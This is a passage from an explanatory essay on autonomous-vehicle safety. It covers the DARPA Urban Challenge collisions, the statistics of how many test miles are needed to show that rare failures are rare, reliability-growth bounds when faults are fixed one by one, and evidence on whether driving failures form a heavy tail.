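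2. A phantom obstacle then appeared for about two seconds. Skynet's recovery routine reversed the car towards the stop line and tried the turn again, first ignoring small obstacles and then lane boundaries as well. It still found no path, so the car waited.
3. Talos should have been queuing behind Skynet's chase car. But a bug had made the lane 3 m too wide in Talos's map, so it drove round the chase car to the stop line. It detected no traffic coming from the left and pulled out to pass Skynet.
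4. Skynet's software found a path at just this moment, and the car moved off at 1.5 m/s. The software ignored Talos, which was outside the lane as Skynet's map showed it.
5. Talos turned right, across the front of Skynet, to line up with the road ahead. About half a second before the impact, its planner ran out of safe paths. Talos braked too late.

Both cars got away with minor scrapes and finished the race.

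Talos failed to give way because its software treated anything slower than 3 m/s, about jogging speed, as a fixed object and predicted movement only for faster objects. If Skynet had been going faster than 3 m/s, Talos would have marked the space in front of Skynet as off limits and yielded.

The MIT team had set the threshold high because a lower one would have produced more phantom moving cars. As a car drives past a wall, more of the wall comes into view and the middle of the visible part shifts, so the wall seems to move. The team had earlier tried recognising vehicles directly, but in June 2007 Talos's software briefly lost track of a car at a junction and then treated it as a new arrival, so Talos went out of turn. The team then switched to sorting objects by whether they moved.

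Neither car could predict well what the other was about to do. Human drivers are wary of pulling in front of an occupied car, even a stationary one. Earlier in the race, a chase-car driver had mounted the kerb to get round Skynet, although there was room on the road. People also look for eye contact, but DARPA's traffic drivers could not get any from the robots, so they watched the robots' front wheels instead.

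Talos's planner also wrongly put staying in its lane ahead of keeping its distance from Skynet. It treated the edge of the lane as a hard limit, whereas driving close to Skynet only made it less likely to choose a path. Both teams had tuned their cars to get into their lanes quickly because the qualifying event included a course with heavy oncoming traffic. But Talos was joining a one-way road, so it had little reason to hurry. Fletcher and colleagues suggest that a planner should relax its lane limits in an emergency if this helps to avoid a crash.

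### The other collision and the near misses

The Boss team's paper reports only one collision between vehicles in the race, but Fletcher and colleagues list two, along with five close calls. In the other collision, about an hour and a half earlier, Talos hit a robot called Caroline in a parking area. Caroline was creeping forward, but Talos's software again treated a slow car as a fixed object and tried to drive round it. Caroline left the race soon afterwards.

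Stationary cars caused a related problem at junctions. Like Boss, Talos judged gaps by how long each approaching car would take to arrive. If a car stops, that time becomes infinite, so the way looks clear even if the car is about to set off again. Talos twice pulled out after another robot had stopped, and the other robot then moved off too. Once, Talos had to brake and swerve.

In another near miss, DARPA halted the University of Pennsylvania's car, Ben, as it moved into a lane where a robot called Knight Rider was stopped. In their published paper, Fletcher and colleagues wrote that Ben had checked for space and already begun to change lanes when DARPA stopped Knight Rider in front of it, which would make the officials partly responsible. In a preprint, they had instead written that Ben's software did not cover passing a stopped car in the lane that Ben has to enter, which would make this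 a situation the programmers had failed to list. The published account is probably more reliable, since a member of Ben's team supplied information for it.

One robot's failure could also create an unusual situation for the others. Knight Rider once got stuck at a junction, and Skynet pulled out to pass the queue behind it. Two more robots then turned into the road and met Skynet head-on in their lane. A reporter wrote in Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007*, apparently about the same jam, that Skynet froze as it tried to pass, but according to Fletcher and colleagues, DARPA had paused it.

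### How unusual were these situations?

Some of the situations were clearly unusual, such as a car reversing out of an empty junction for no visible reason, which human drivers seldom see. But waiting at a stop line and meeting a car that creeps forward are both routine. In many cases the road was ordinary and something in the software was unusual, such as an out-of-date list or a badly drawn lane. The logs therefore give only mixed support to the claim that the remaining failures happen in unusual situations.

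Some failures were simply bugs. During qualifying, Boss's cautious settings kept it from finding a way past two parked cars, and a bug in the recovery system then sent it towards a goal 30 m behind it. In the final, Boss hesitated at the end of a dirt road because a badly calibrated laser registered the ground as an obstacle. Better testing could have caught errors like these, and they are weak evidence of how hard driving is.

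Fletcher and colleagues treat the extra-wide lane as a bug but argue that the other causes of their collision were "more than just bugs" because they reflected hard trade-offs. Their argument is convincing for the 3 m/s threshold, which played a part in both collisions, since lowering it would have caused more false alarms.

We can't conclude much from the number of incidents, because there were so few cars, they raced for only about six hours, and their software was still immature. Fletcher and colleagues compiled the list of collisions and close calls from the webcast and vehicle logs, and six of the seven incidents involve their own teams' cars, Talos or Skynet. They may well have missed close calls between other robots.

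### A playbook of 250 situations

Boss's engineers had a playbook of more than 250 driving events. For each event, they recorded how the car should behave, how important the test was and how thoroughly they had run it. They spent 65 days testing the whole system between February and October 2007, and within 48 hours of each test they circulated a report that included the requirements they had yet to check.

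Even so, Boss made its needless U-turn at a stop line, one of the most routine situations in the playbook. The dust incident required a kerb, dust, a blind spot and a branch in combination. A list of 250 situations contains 31,125 possible pairs and more than 2.5 million possible groups of three. Many of these could never occur together, but a team could test only a small fraction of the rest on a real car.

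Urmson and colleagues concluded in 2008 that validation, or showing that a car is safe enough for its intended use, was an unsolved problem. Engineers could prove a path-planning algorithm correct because it does not deal directly with the outside world. They could not do the same for the sensors and the software that builds a picture of the road, and a correct planner can still make a bad decision if that picture is wrong. The team's tests had worked fairly well for a race, but the team expected such testing to fall short as cars approached the reliability needed for sale, and knew of no formal method that could replace it.

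## How many miles it takes to show that a rare failure is rare

The obvious way to show that a car is safe is to drive it a long way and count its failures. This works when failures are common, but the distance required quickly becomes enormous as they get rarer.

### The zero-failure formula

Suppose a car fails at a constant average rate of r per mile. The chance of driving one mile without a failure is 1 − r, and the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ. When r is small, this is almost exactly e^(−rn), where e is about 2.718.

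A tester whose car has not yet failed can use this to rule out high values of r. By convention, the tester rules out any rate that would have produced such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time:

- e^(−rn) = 0.05
- rn = ln 20, or about 3
- n = about 3 ÷ r

To claim with 95 percent confidence that a car fails less than once per million miles, a tester needs about three million miles without a failure. The 95 percent means that a car with a higher failure rate would have had at most a 5 percent chance of driving that far without failing. It is not the probability that the tested car is that safe.

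Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to American road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research organisation RAND. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing that a self-driving car is at least as safe takes 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need about 12.5 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the test would take 3.9 million miles without an injury, which the same fleet could cover in two months.

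Even a good car could easily fail a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would be involved in three deaths over that distance on average, and would have only a 5 percent chance of passing. A car twice as safe would pass 22 percent of the time, and one ten times as safe would pass 74 percent.

Newer death rates barely change the result. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts the rate for 2025 at 1.10, which makes the required distance 272 million miles. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports an NHTSA estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the distance to 294 million miles. That rate probably understates the risk of human driving a little, since the rate for the first half of 2025 was also lower than the full-year rate. The National Safety Council's *Traffic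 Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* puts the rate for the same six months at 1.12, which gives 267 million miles. The council's count is higher at least partly because it includes deaths on private roads, according to Land Line's *Driving was up, but traffic fatalities were down in 2025* (2026).

### Measuring the rate

Over such distances some deaths are likely, and then the tester has to estimate the rate from the number of deaths. Chance makes a count of x rare events vary by about √x, so the 95 percent range is roughly x ± 1.96√x. As a fraction of the count, the margin of error is 1.96 ÷ √x. Kalra and Paddock asked how far the cars would have to drive to bring this down to 20 percent:

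- 1.96 ÷ √x = 0.2
- x = (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² = 96 deaths
- n = 96 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) = about 8.8 billion miles

The fleet of 100 cars would need 400 years for this. Showing that a car is 20 percent safer than human drivers takes even longer. If the car really is 20 percent safer, driving 5 billion miles gives only an even chance of showing it, and an 80 percent chance requires 11 billion miles. If the car is only 5 percent safer, the distance rises to 215 billion miles.

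A much safer car needs far fewer miles. For a car that halves the death rate, the same formula gives about 1.1 billion miles, but that distance would involve only about six deaths, too few for the formula to be accurate. The distance needed therefore depends heavily on how safe the car is, which nobody knows at the start.

### The same argument about aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem long before robotaxis. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli at NASA considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure every 10 billion hours on average. Testing one computer until it failed would take an average of 1.14 million years. With 10,000 computers running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

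The target for cars is much easier to meet. At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death every 3.7 million hours, so the aircraft requirement is roughly 2,700 times as strict. A big enough fleet could conceivably drive the necessary miles.

Butler and Finelli also asked whether testers could save time by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. For one small program, testers would still have needed about 340,000 years to find the last bug they had to remove.

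Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, studied this question using Bayesian inference, a method for updating beliefs with new evidence. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and it runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t ÷ (t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a 0.1 percent chance of lasting another million.

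Somebody who is very confident after a short test must therefore have been very confident before it. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the observer wants an even chance that the program will run for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only a thousand. The observer must more or less believe before the test that the program has that chance.

### How much prior knowledge helps

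Before a car goes on the road, its developers have learned something about its safety by running simulations, testing the parts and fitting backup systems, and it seems wasteful to ignore that knowledge. But to use it, ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate before the test. An engineer can perhaps defend one or two of these probabilities but has to make up the rest, and when the test produces few or no failures, the made-up ones can determine the result.

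*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90 percent confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers". Many priors fit that statement, so the assessor reports the result from the one that gives the least confidence after the test.

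When there have been no deaths, the worst prior is simple. It gives the car a 90 percent chance of only just meeting the goal and a 10 percent chance of being very slightly worse than human drivers. A terrible car would soon reveal itself, whereas one that is barely too dangerous is the hardest to catch. Let b be the assessor's belief that the car meets the goal, g the death rate at the goal and h the human death rate. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is:

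- confidence = b·e^(−gn) ÷ [b·e^(−gn) + (1 − b)·e^(−hn)]

Setting this to 95 percent and solving for n gives:

- n = ln[19 × (1 − b) ÷ b] ÷ (h − g)

For b = 0.9, the logarithm is 0.75. Dividing 0.75 by the difference between the two death rates, 1.08 per 100 million miles, gives 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. Zhao and colleagues also give the result for b = 0.1, and the other two rows are calculated from the formula.

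| Belief before the test that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 476 million |
| 50 percent | 273 million |
| 90 percent | 69 million |
| 95 percent | 0 |

A 50 percent belief barely shortens the distance from RAND's 275 million miles, and a weaker belief makes it longer. The last row looks odd but is logical, since someone who is already 95 percent sure doesn't need a test to become 95 percent sure. The method reduces the miles needed only to the extent that other evidence already supports the belief.

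To justify a belief of 90 percent, Zhao and colleagues suggest relying largely on simple backup systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can check these by conventional methods. The assessor should also look at how often similar systems, checked in similar ways, turned out to be as safe as expected. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded all s times it was used, an observer who started with no opinion should put its chance of succeeding next time at (s + 1) ÷ (s + 2). Reaching 90 percent therefore takes eight successes in a row, and no robotaxi company has eight earlier systems that proved 100 times safer than human drivers.

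The method also becomes much stricter once people die. With 43 deaths, it takes 79 billion miles to show that the car is 20 percent safer than human drivers, compared with 5 billion in the RAND analysis. The assessor has said only that the car probably meets the safety goal, which leaves open the possibility that a car meeting the goal would almost never kill anyone. If so, each death is strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it.

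### Software updates and new cities

All these calculations assume that the car and the conditions it drives in stay the same. In December 2025, members of a mailing list for safety engineers argued about how much this matters. Derek Jones suspected that Kalra and Paddock had picked numbers to fit a conclusion, which seems unfair because their death rate comes from official statistics. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, called their paper dated and pointed out that each software update, perhaps every week, could invalidate the experience gathered before it. Ladkin, in the same source, did not think the paper's questions or calculations were dated.

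Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, conceded that the assumption of no change is normally wrong, but defended the calculation as a best case. If a company's claim fails even when every mile counts, it must also fail when some don't. That defence works if the company relies on mileage alone. Strong prior evidence can reduce the miles needed, but a company without it has to treat the best-case mileage as a minimum.

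Zhao and colleagues calculated how many miles a self-driving car must be driven after a software update. Suppose the old software has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to reach 95 percent confidence under the strong prior. The company then installs a new version that it believes is no less safe. If the company is certain of this, the old miles count in full and the new version needs none of its own. If the company is 99 percent sure, the new version needs about 19 million miles without a death. If it is 80 percent sure, the new version needs about 170 million.

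The last figure is larger than the 69 million miles the old version needed from scratch. The calculation for the old version started from a 90 percent belief that it met the safety goal, while the new one starts only from the weaker assurance that the new version is probably no worse than the old.

An assessor cannot assume that a fix makes the car safer. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much harm the new fault might do. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) also point out in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that the redesign after a fatal crash may make earlier data obsolete.

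A similar problem arises when the same car moves to new conditions. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven safely through autumn and winter and will now drive through spring and summer in the same city. In their invented example, difficult situations make up 14 percent of winter driving and 9 percent of summer driving, and the assessor is 90 percent sure that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 winter situations without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less evidence, because it cannot remove the remaining doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

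### Test miles unlike the miles of use

The mix of conditions matters most when a car is good at routine driving and bad at something rare. A car might, for example, be involved in 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles on clear roads and 50 per 100 million on ice. In a city where 0.1 percent of its miles are icy, its overall rate is 0.55, about half the human rate. In a city where 2 percent are icy, its rate is 1.49, higher than the human rate.

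Testing in the first city would almost certainly miss the problem. A test of 275 million miles there would include only 275,000 icy miles, on which even this car would be involved in an average of 0.14 deaths. A large total can therefore provide very little evidence about any one unusual situation, and a real car faces many of them.

Long failure-free stretches can also mislead because the formulas treat each mile as independent, when good and bad conditions both tend to come in runs. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, allowed for some doubt about independence and found that confidence rose at first as failure-free experience grew, but eventually fell. A very long clean record may just mean that the system has been working in easy conditions.

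### Which human drivers?

The human death rate is also an imperfect benchmark. Kalra and Paddock note that one year's figure only estimates the underlying rate, that many injuries and crashes go unreported, and that human driving gets safer as cars improve. The US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. It has hardly fallen since, so improvement in human driving has mattered less than they might have expected.

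The choice of comparison matters more. The national rate includes motorcycles, heavy lorries and drunk drivers, and covers roads and weather that a robotaxi may never encounter. If a fairer comparison group had half the national death rate, the 275 million miles needed would become 550 million. Koopman warns that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering baseline, for example by comparing their driving in low-risk conditions with an average that includes high-risk ones. He also objects to relying on the overall rate alone, because self-driving cars could reduce total deaths while driving negligently or shifting risk onto particular people.

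### What the logs leave out

In August 2026, Salako and Muhammad focused on how much detail the records need. They considered a safety monitor that checks each of the car's planned movements and either allows it or steps in. The monitor can fail by stepping in needlessly or by allowing something dangerous. A crude log records only that the monitor failed, while a detailed one records which of the two mistakes it made.

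If the monitor has never failed, both logs support the same claim. After one failure, the difference between the logs matters a great deal. In one case, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then a single mistake. To regain the earlier confidence, an assessor with the crude log needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions, while one with the detailed log needs about 10 trillion more.

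An assessor with a more detailed log needs more evidence because a good monitor might almost never make this particular kind of mistake. If so, seeing the mistake even once suggests that the monitor is not good. An assessor with the crude log can't see that possibility and so regains confidence too easily. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every mixture of mistakes that fits the log and using the lowest.

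If the assessor cannot rule out that the monitor is good and never makes one of the two mistakes, no amount of later success is enough. This extreme result probably reflects the weakness of the prior evidence more than anything about the monitor. Salako and Muhammad also count decisions and do not convert them into miles or crashes. Still, their calculations give companies a good reason to record exactly how a system failed.

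### What large fleets change

Robotaxi companies now have far more than the 100 cars Kalra and Paddock assumed. Waymo's total rose from 127 million driverless miles in September 2025 to 170.7 million in December, according to *Waymo Safety Methodology*, a compilation of the company's safety publications. RAND's test fleet would need two years to drive the roughly 44 million miles that Waymo added in those three months. At Waymo's pace, 275 million miles take about 19 months. The 8.8 billion miles needed for a precise estimate would still take 50 years, or five years if the fleet drove ten times as many miles a year.

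Large fleets solve much of the problem of driving enough miles to show that a rare failure is rare. They also make testing more representative, because trips with paying passengers reflect how the cars are used, at least in cities where the service already runs. When the service enters a new city, it has almost no such miles there.

Large fleets only partly solve the problem of software updates. At 44 million miles a quarter, a fleet covers about 3.4 million miles a week, close to the 3.9 million needed for injuries under the zero-failure formula. A company could therefore notice within weeks if an update caused a large rise in injuries. To detect such a rise in deaths, it would have to leave the software unchanged for about 80 weeks. Driving more miles also doesn't help determine which human drivers are the right comparison.

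A commercial fleet also provides this evidence only after the public has started sharing the road with it, whereas Kalra and Paddock asked what a company could prove beforehand. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, illustrates the early risk with airliners. Suppose 90 percent of new models crash at most once in 10 million flights, but the other 10 percent crash once in 100. A flight on a brand-new model then has about a one in 1,000 chance of crashing, almost entirely because of that 10 percent.

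A run of safe flights quickly makes the highest crash rates unlikely. An aircraft model that crashes once in 100 flights would almost never complete 1,000 without a crash, which is a good argument for starting with a small fleet and expanding gradually. But a model that crashes once in 100,000 flights would complete the same 1,000 without a crash 99 percent of the time.

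## Why finding and fixing failures one by one slows down

When a test car gets something wrong, engineers look for the cause, change the software and send the car out again. How much this improves the car depends partly on how many different kinds of failure there are.

### Two cars with the same failure rate

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary cars. Each has one dangerous surprise per million miles, meaning a situation that nobody planned for and that the car handles unsafely. One, here called the short-list car, faces 100 kinds of surprise, each once every 100 million miles. The other, the long-list car, faces 100,000 kinds, each once every 100 billion miles.

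Suppose each car drives a billion test miles. The short-list car meets each kind about ten times, so its engineers have plenty of chances to fix every one. The chance that a particular kind never turns up is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. If every fix works, the surprise rate falls to an average of one per 22 billion miles, and most likely no surprises are left.

The long-list car has only a 1 percent chance of meeting any particular kind of surprise. Its engineers find about 1,000 kinds and fix them all, ten times as many fixes as the short-list car needed. But 99,000 kinds remain, so the car now has a surprise every 1.01 million miles instead of every million.

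Early in testing, it would be hard to tell the cars apart. After 10 million miles, each would have had about ten surprises, and even for the car with the short list, there would be a 63 percent chance that all ten were of different kinds.

### How much risk can remain

In practice nobody knows how rare each kind of failure is. In *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, Bishop and Bloomfield found a limit on the remaining risk that holds however rare each kind is. They wrote about faults in ordinary software, but for a car, a fault can mean anything that a single fix would remove.

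1. A fault that causes r failures per mile has a chance of e^(−rT) of staying hidden for T miles, by the same reasoning as the zero-failure formula.
2. If it stays hidden, it goes on causing r failures per mile. If it shows itself, engineers fix it and it causes none. On average, it therefore contributes r·e^(−rT) to the failure rate after T miles.
3. This is small for a common fault, which engineers have probably found, and also for a very rare one, which hardly ever matters. The derivative with respect to r is e^(−rT)(1 − rT), which is zero when r = 1/T, so the worst fault is one that appears about once in the distance tested.
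4. Such a fault contributes 1/(eT). N faults together therefore contribute at most N/(eT).

The table applies this to Koopman's cars. "Actual" is the average distance between surprises after testing and fixing, and "guaranteed" is the minimum that the bound implies, eT/N.

| Test miles | Short-list car, actual | Short-list car, guaranteed | Long-list car, actual | Long-list car, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
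| 100 million | 2.7 million | 2.7 million | 1.001 million | 2,700 |
| 1 billion | 22 billion | 27 million | 1.01 million | 27,000 |
| 100 billion | practically unlimited | 2.7 billion | 2.7 million | 2.7 million |

After a billion miles, the guarantee for the short-list car is far too pessimistic but still useful. The guarantee for the long-list car is worthless, because it is lower than the million miles between surprises that the car started with. That guarantee shows no improvement until 37 billion miles. Even after 100 billion, the long-list car is only 2.7 times as safe as it was at the start.

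A real car probably has some common faults and some very rare ones. Bishop and Bloomfield also consider a case where every tenfold range of failure rates contains the same number of faults. If that number is 23, the failure rate after T miles is about 10/T. The car fails once per million miles after 10 million miles of testing, once per 10 million after 100 million, and once per 100 million after a billion. Each tenfold improvement takes ten times as many miles and reveals only another 23 faults. A fleet that drives the same distance every year would improve quickly at first and then more and more slowly, even if its engineers made no mistakes.

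This is probably a better model of a real car than either of Koopman's, and research on ordinary software gives it some support. Bishop and Bloomfield's *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction* cites earlier research suggesting that the failure rates of software faults follow a log-normal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Such rates can easily span several orders of magnitude.

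### What the bound assumes about fixes

The bound assumes that engineers notice every failure and fix the fault immediately, that the fix doesn't affect any other fault, and that driving conditions stay the same. Bishop and Bloomfield worked out what happens when some of these assumptions fail. If each fault causes d failures before engineers fix it, the bound becomes Nd/(eT), so with d = 3, reaching the same bound takes three times as many miles. A new fault introduced by a bad fix matters less as mileage grows. For faults that appear only in a new city, the bound starts again from zero miles.

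The bound held up fairly well against real failure records. In one experiment with 31 known faults, most failures came later than the bound required, and a faulty fix caused the one that came much too early. A telephone exchange system sometimes did more than ten times better than the bound. The system did worse when engineers installed exchanges at new sites, apparently because different settings and usage triggered different faults. But most of the systems studied were mass-produced industrial ones, which fit the bound's assumptions better than a robotaxi does.

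The assumption about fixes is especially doubtful for machine learning. Retraining a neural network can change its behaviour in many situations, including some it used to handle well. Retraining may also fail to fix the original problem, as happened with Waymo's cars and school buses. Koopman speculates that bad behaviour is harder to train out of end-to-end models because it is difficult to work out which training data would change it.

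The list of faults can also grow. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of electric scooters, which nobody foresaw and many training sets lack, so a perception system would probably classify the riders as pedestrians. If new kinds of failure keep appearing and each has to happen once before anyone fixes it, the failure rate eventually levels off at the rate new kinds appear.

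### When one fix covers many situations

It is easy to produce an enormous number of possible failures on paper. The forum post *What’s Hard About Long Tails?* imagines a car with 100 subsystems in which any six can interact to cause a new problem. It calculates 100⁶, or a trillion, places for problems to occur, and concludes that fixing them one at a time would never make a dent. (The calculation counts the same six subsystems in every possible order. There are really about 1.2 billion different groups of six, which hardly helps the engineers.)

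A commenter on the post replied that this makes the failures numerous but not likely, since most of the billion interactions may never cause trouble. The commenter thought real failures at the time looked more like single errors by one part of the system, such as mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one.

A rare situation is not necessarily a difficult one. Abrecht and colleagues describe a car that meets an unfamiliar road sign requiring it to stop. If the car mistakes the sign for another that also requires stopping, it still does the right thing. A sofa in the road is also rare, but a car that avoids all large solid objects doesn't need to recognize it. A long list of strange things seen on the road is therefore not evidence that cars fail in many ways. Koopman's example allows for this by counting only surprises that the car handles unsafely.

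Failures that look different can also have the same cause. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) examined failures of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in simulation. In one case, low sun blinded the camera, and the perception software correctly assigned high uncertainty to the position of the car ahead. The planner handled this uncertainty badly, shifted its estimate of the car's position forward, and accelerated into the car. A planner that treated uncertain positions cautiously should also do better in fog, in heavy rain or with a dirty lens, so one repair could fix several failures.

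Suppose the long-list car's 100,000 kinds of surprise have only 100 underlying causes, each responsible for 1,000 kinds. If engineers fix the underlying cause whenever they see a surprise, the long-list car improves exactly as fast as the short-list car. The N in the bound is therefore the number of separate repairs needed, which could be far smaller than the number of kinds of surprise.

Almost all the kinds have to share causes for sharing to have this effect. If half of the 100,000 kinds share 50 causes and the other half have nothing in common, a billion miles of testing removes the shared half but leaves nearly all the rest. The car then has a surprise every 2 million miles instead of every 1 million.

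People are the best evidence that general skills can cover many situations. Liu and Feng point out that humans typically learn to drive in under 100 hours. That figure understates the learning involved a little, since a learner driver has already spent many years learning how people and objects behave. But it still shows that a driver doesn't need to practise every kind of surprise separately.

Koopman writes that the safety question has always been about catching enough edge cases, rather than all of them, for people to accept the risk from the rest. He thinks reaching that point is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all.

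### The curse of rarity

Rare failures are also hard to learn from. Engineers train a neural network by running it on a batch of examples and calculating a gradient, which gives the direction to change each parameter. Liu and Feng argued in *Nature Communications* in 2024 that if very few examples are relevant to danger, noise from the others obscures the useful part of the gradient, a problem they call the "curse of rarity".

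Liu and Feng's theorem compares two ways of estimating the gradient. The ordinary way averages the gradients from all the examples. The filtered way sets the gradient from each routine example to zero before averaging, so only the critical examples contribute. Liu and Feng explained in the 2022 version of their paper that critical examples have to include near misses as well as crashes, because the network also needs to learn from successful escapes.

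Let Y be the gradient from one example for a single parameter, μ its average, and ρ the share of examples that are critical. The theorem needs two conditions:

- Routine examples contribute nothing on average. Each may push the parameter up or down, but the pushes cancel out.
- The average of Y² is the same for critical examples as for all examples. This holds if the size of the gradient is independent of whether the example is critical.

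Under the first condition, both estimates are right on average. The second condition allows a comparison of their variances, which measure the noise. For a single example, with E[Y²] standing for the average of Y²:

- ordinary variance = E[Y²] − μ²
- filtered variance = ρE[Y²] − μ²

Since ρ is less than 1, filtering cuts the variance by a factor of at least 1/ρ. If one example in a million is critical, the variance falls by a factor of at least a million.

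Filtering out routine examples doesn't make critical ones any more common. Suppose every example's gradient has the same size, the routine gradients cancel out, and the critical ones all point the same way. Estimating the average gradient to within about 10 percent then takes 100 trillion examples without filtering and 100 million with it. Only about 100 of those 100 million are critical, but developers still have to collect the rest to find them.

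The factor of a million depends heavily on the independence assumption. If gradients from critical examples are typically 100 times as large as those from routine ones, filtering reduces the variance only about 100-fold. If they are 1,000 times as large, filtering only halves the variance. If routine examples produce no gradient, they add no noise, so removing them doesn't reduce the variance.

Liu and Feng say that the independence assumption is most plausible at the start of training, when the network's parameters are random. But a network just starting to drive has a lot to learn from routine examples, so the first condition fails. Once it drives well, routine examples probably produce small gradients and surprising ones large gradients, so the second condition fails. The conditions fit better in Liu and Feng's own application, where a network learns to control simulated traffic that challenges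 the car being tested, because the network learns very little from uneventful moments.

Liu and Feng note that neither condition has to hold exactly, and the general problem seems real even if the factor is well below a million. They report that existing methods for training on lopsided data usually work for ratios of up to about 1,000 to 1, while the ratio for safety-critical perception in driving often exceeds a million to 1. The problem also gets worse as a car improves, because a safer car produces fewer critical examples.

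They also argue that it is not essential whether dangerous events have a long-tailed distribution, because the main problem is their rarity. That holds for their theorem, which depends on the total share of critical examples and not on how many kinds there are. But the distribution does matter when engineers find and fix failures one by one. Koopman's two cars start with the same rate of surprises, but after a billion miles one car's rate is about 22,000 times the other's.

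### Is the tail really heavy?

The argument that progress slows therefore depends largely on how many separate kinds of failure there are and how rare they are. Koopman was cautious about this in 2018. One of his slides labelled the real world a "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)", and in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* he wrote only that such a distribution "could" defeat a simple process of driving, failing and fixing. By 2026 he was more confident, based on the industry's experience rather than a measurement.

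The most direct measurement of a heavy tail in driving concerns something slightly different. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, studied recordings of human-driven and automated vehicles in the United States, Europe and China. A neural network predicted each vehicle's next acceleration and a standard deviation for the prediction. The team then measured how many standard deviations the vehicle actually departed from it. They found that the chance of a departure larger than s closely follows

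- chance = (1 + s/a)^(1/k)

where a is positive and k negative, and both vary between datasets. This is a shifted power law, which falls much more slowly than a bell curve. A bell curve puts departures of more than five standard deviations at less than one in a million. On average, the observed frequency was about 71,000 times higher than that.

That figure probably exaggerates how heavy the tail is. With the published values for one set of automated vehicles, MicroSimACC, the formula puts about 21 percent of departures beyond five standard deviations. No more than 4 percent of any set of values can lie that far from the average, so the network must have underestimated the standard deviation for those vehicles, which makes some ordinary variation look surprising.

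Chen and colleagues measured how large the departures were, but even a perfect measurement of size would not show how many kinds of surprise there are. Thousands of extreme departures could all be hard braking for the same reason. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) doesn't show this either. It tests four ways of scoring how surprising a manoeuvre is, but on only two events recorded by Waymo's cars.

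*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) calculates how many recorded situations would give a 95 percent chance of having seen every kind. The calculation assumes that one kind is still undiscovered and sets how rare it is. The answer is usually about 3,000 if the missing kind makes up one situation in 1,000, and about 30,000 if it makes up one in 10,000. However, three of the four distributions tested were invented, and the method can't rule out thousands of kinds that are each rarer than the one assumed.

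Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, applied the method to about 14,000 three-second scenes from German motorways. A neural network sorted the scenes into categories. If a missing category makes up one scene in 1,000, a complete collection takes about 3,900 scenes with 64 categories and about 30,000 with 128. The recordings are therefore more than sufficient with 64 categories but less than half of what is needed with 128, and Roßberg and colleagues found no reliable way to choose the number of categories.

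Experts also have trouble identifying the causes of perception failures. In *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023), they examined 206 scenes that statistical tests had flagged in a search for these causes, and could suggest a new cause for only 111. For one scene they suggested three, including cars loaded on a trailer and mistakes in the labels used to check the system.

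A more promising approach is to check how often surprises repeat. The Good-Turing estimate, a statistical method from 1953, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations to approximate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. After 100 surprises, the estimate would be about 37 percent for Koopman's short-list car and nearly 100 percent for the long-list car.

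*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops a version that gives an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure, which developers can check as often as they like during testing. They tested it on coding agents, not cars. The test situations must resemble those of actual use or differ from them in a known way. Without any data, no useful limit is possible, because rare kinds of failure could together be common enough to keep the chance of an unseen one close to 1.

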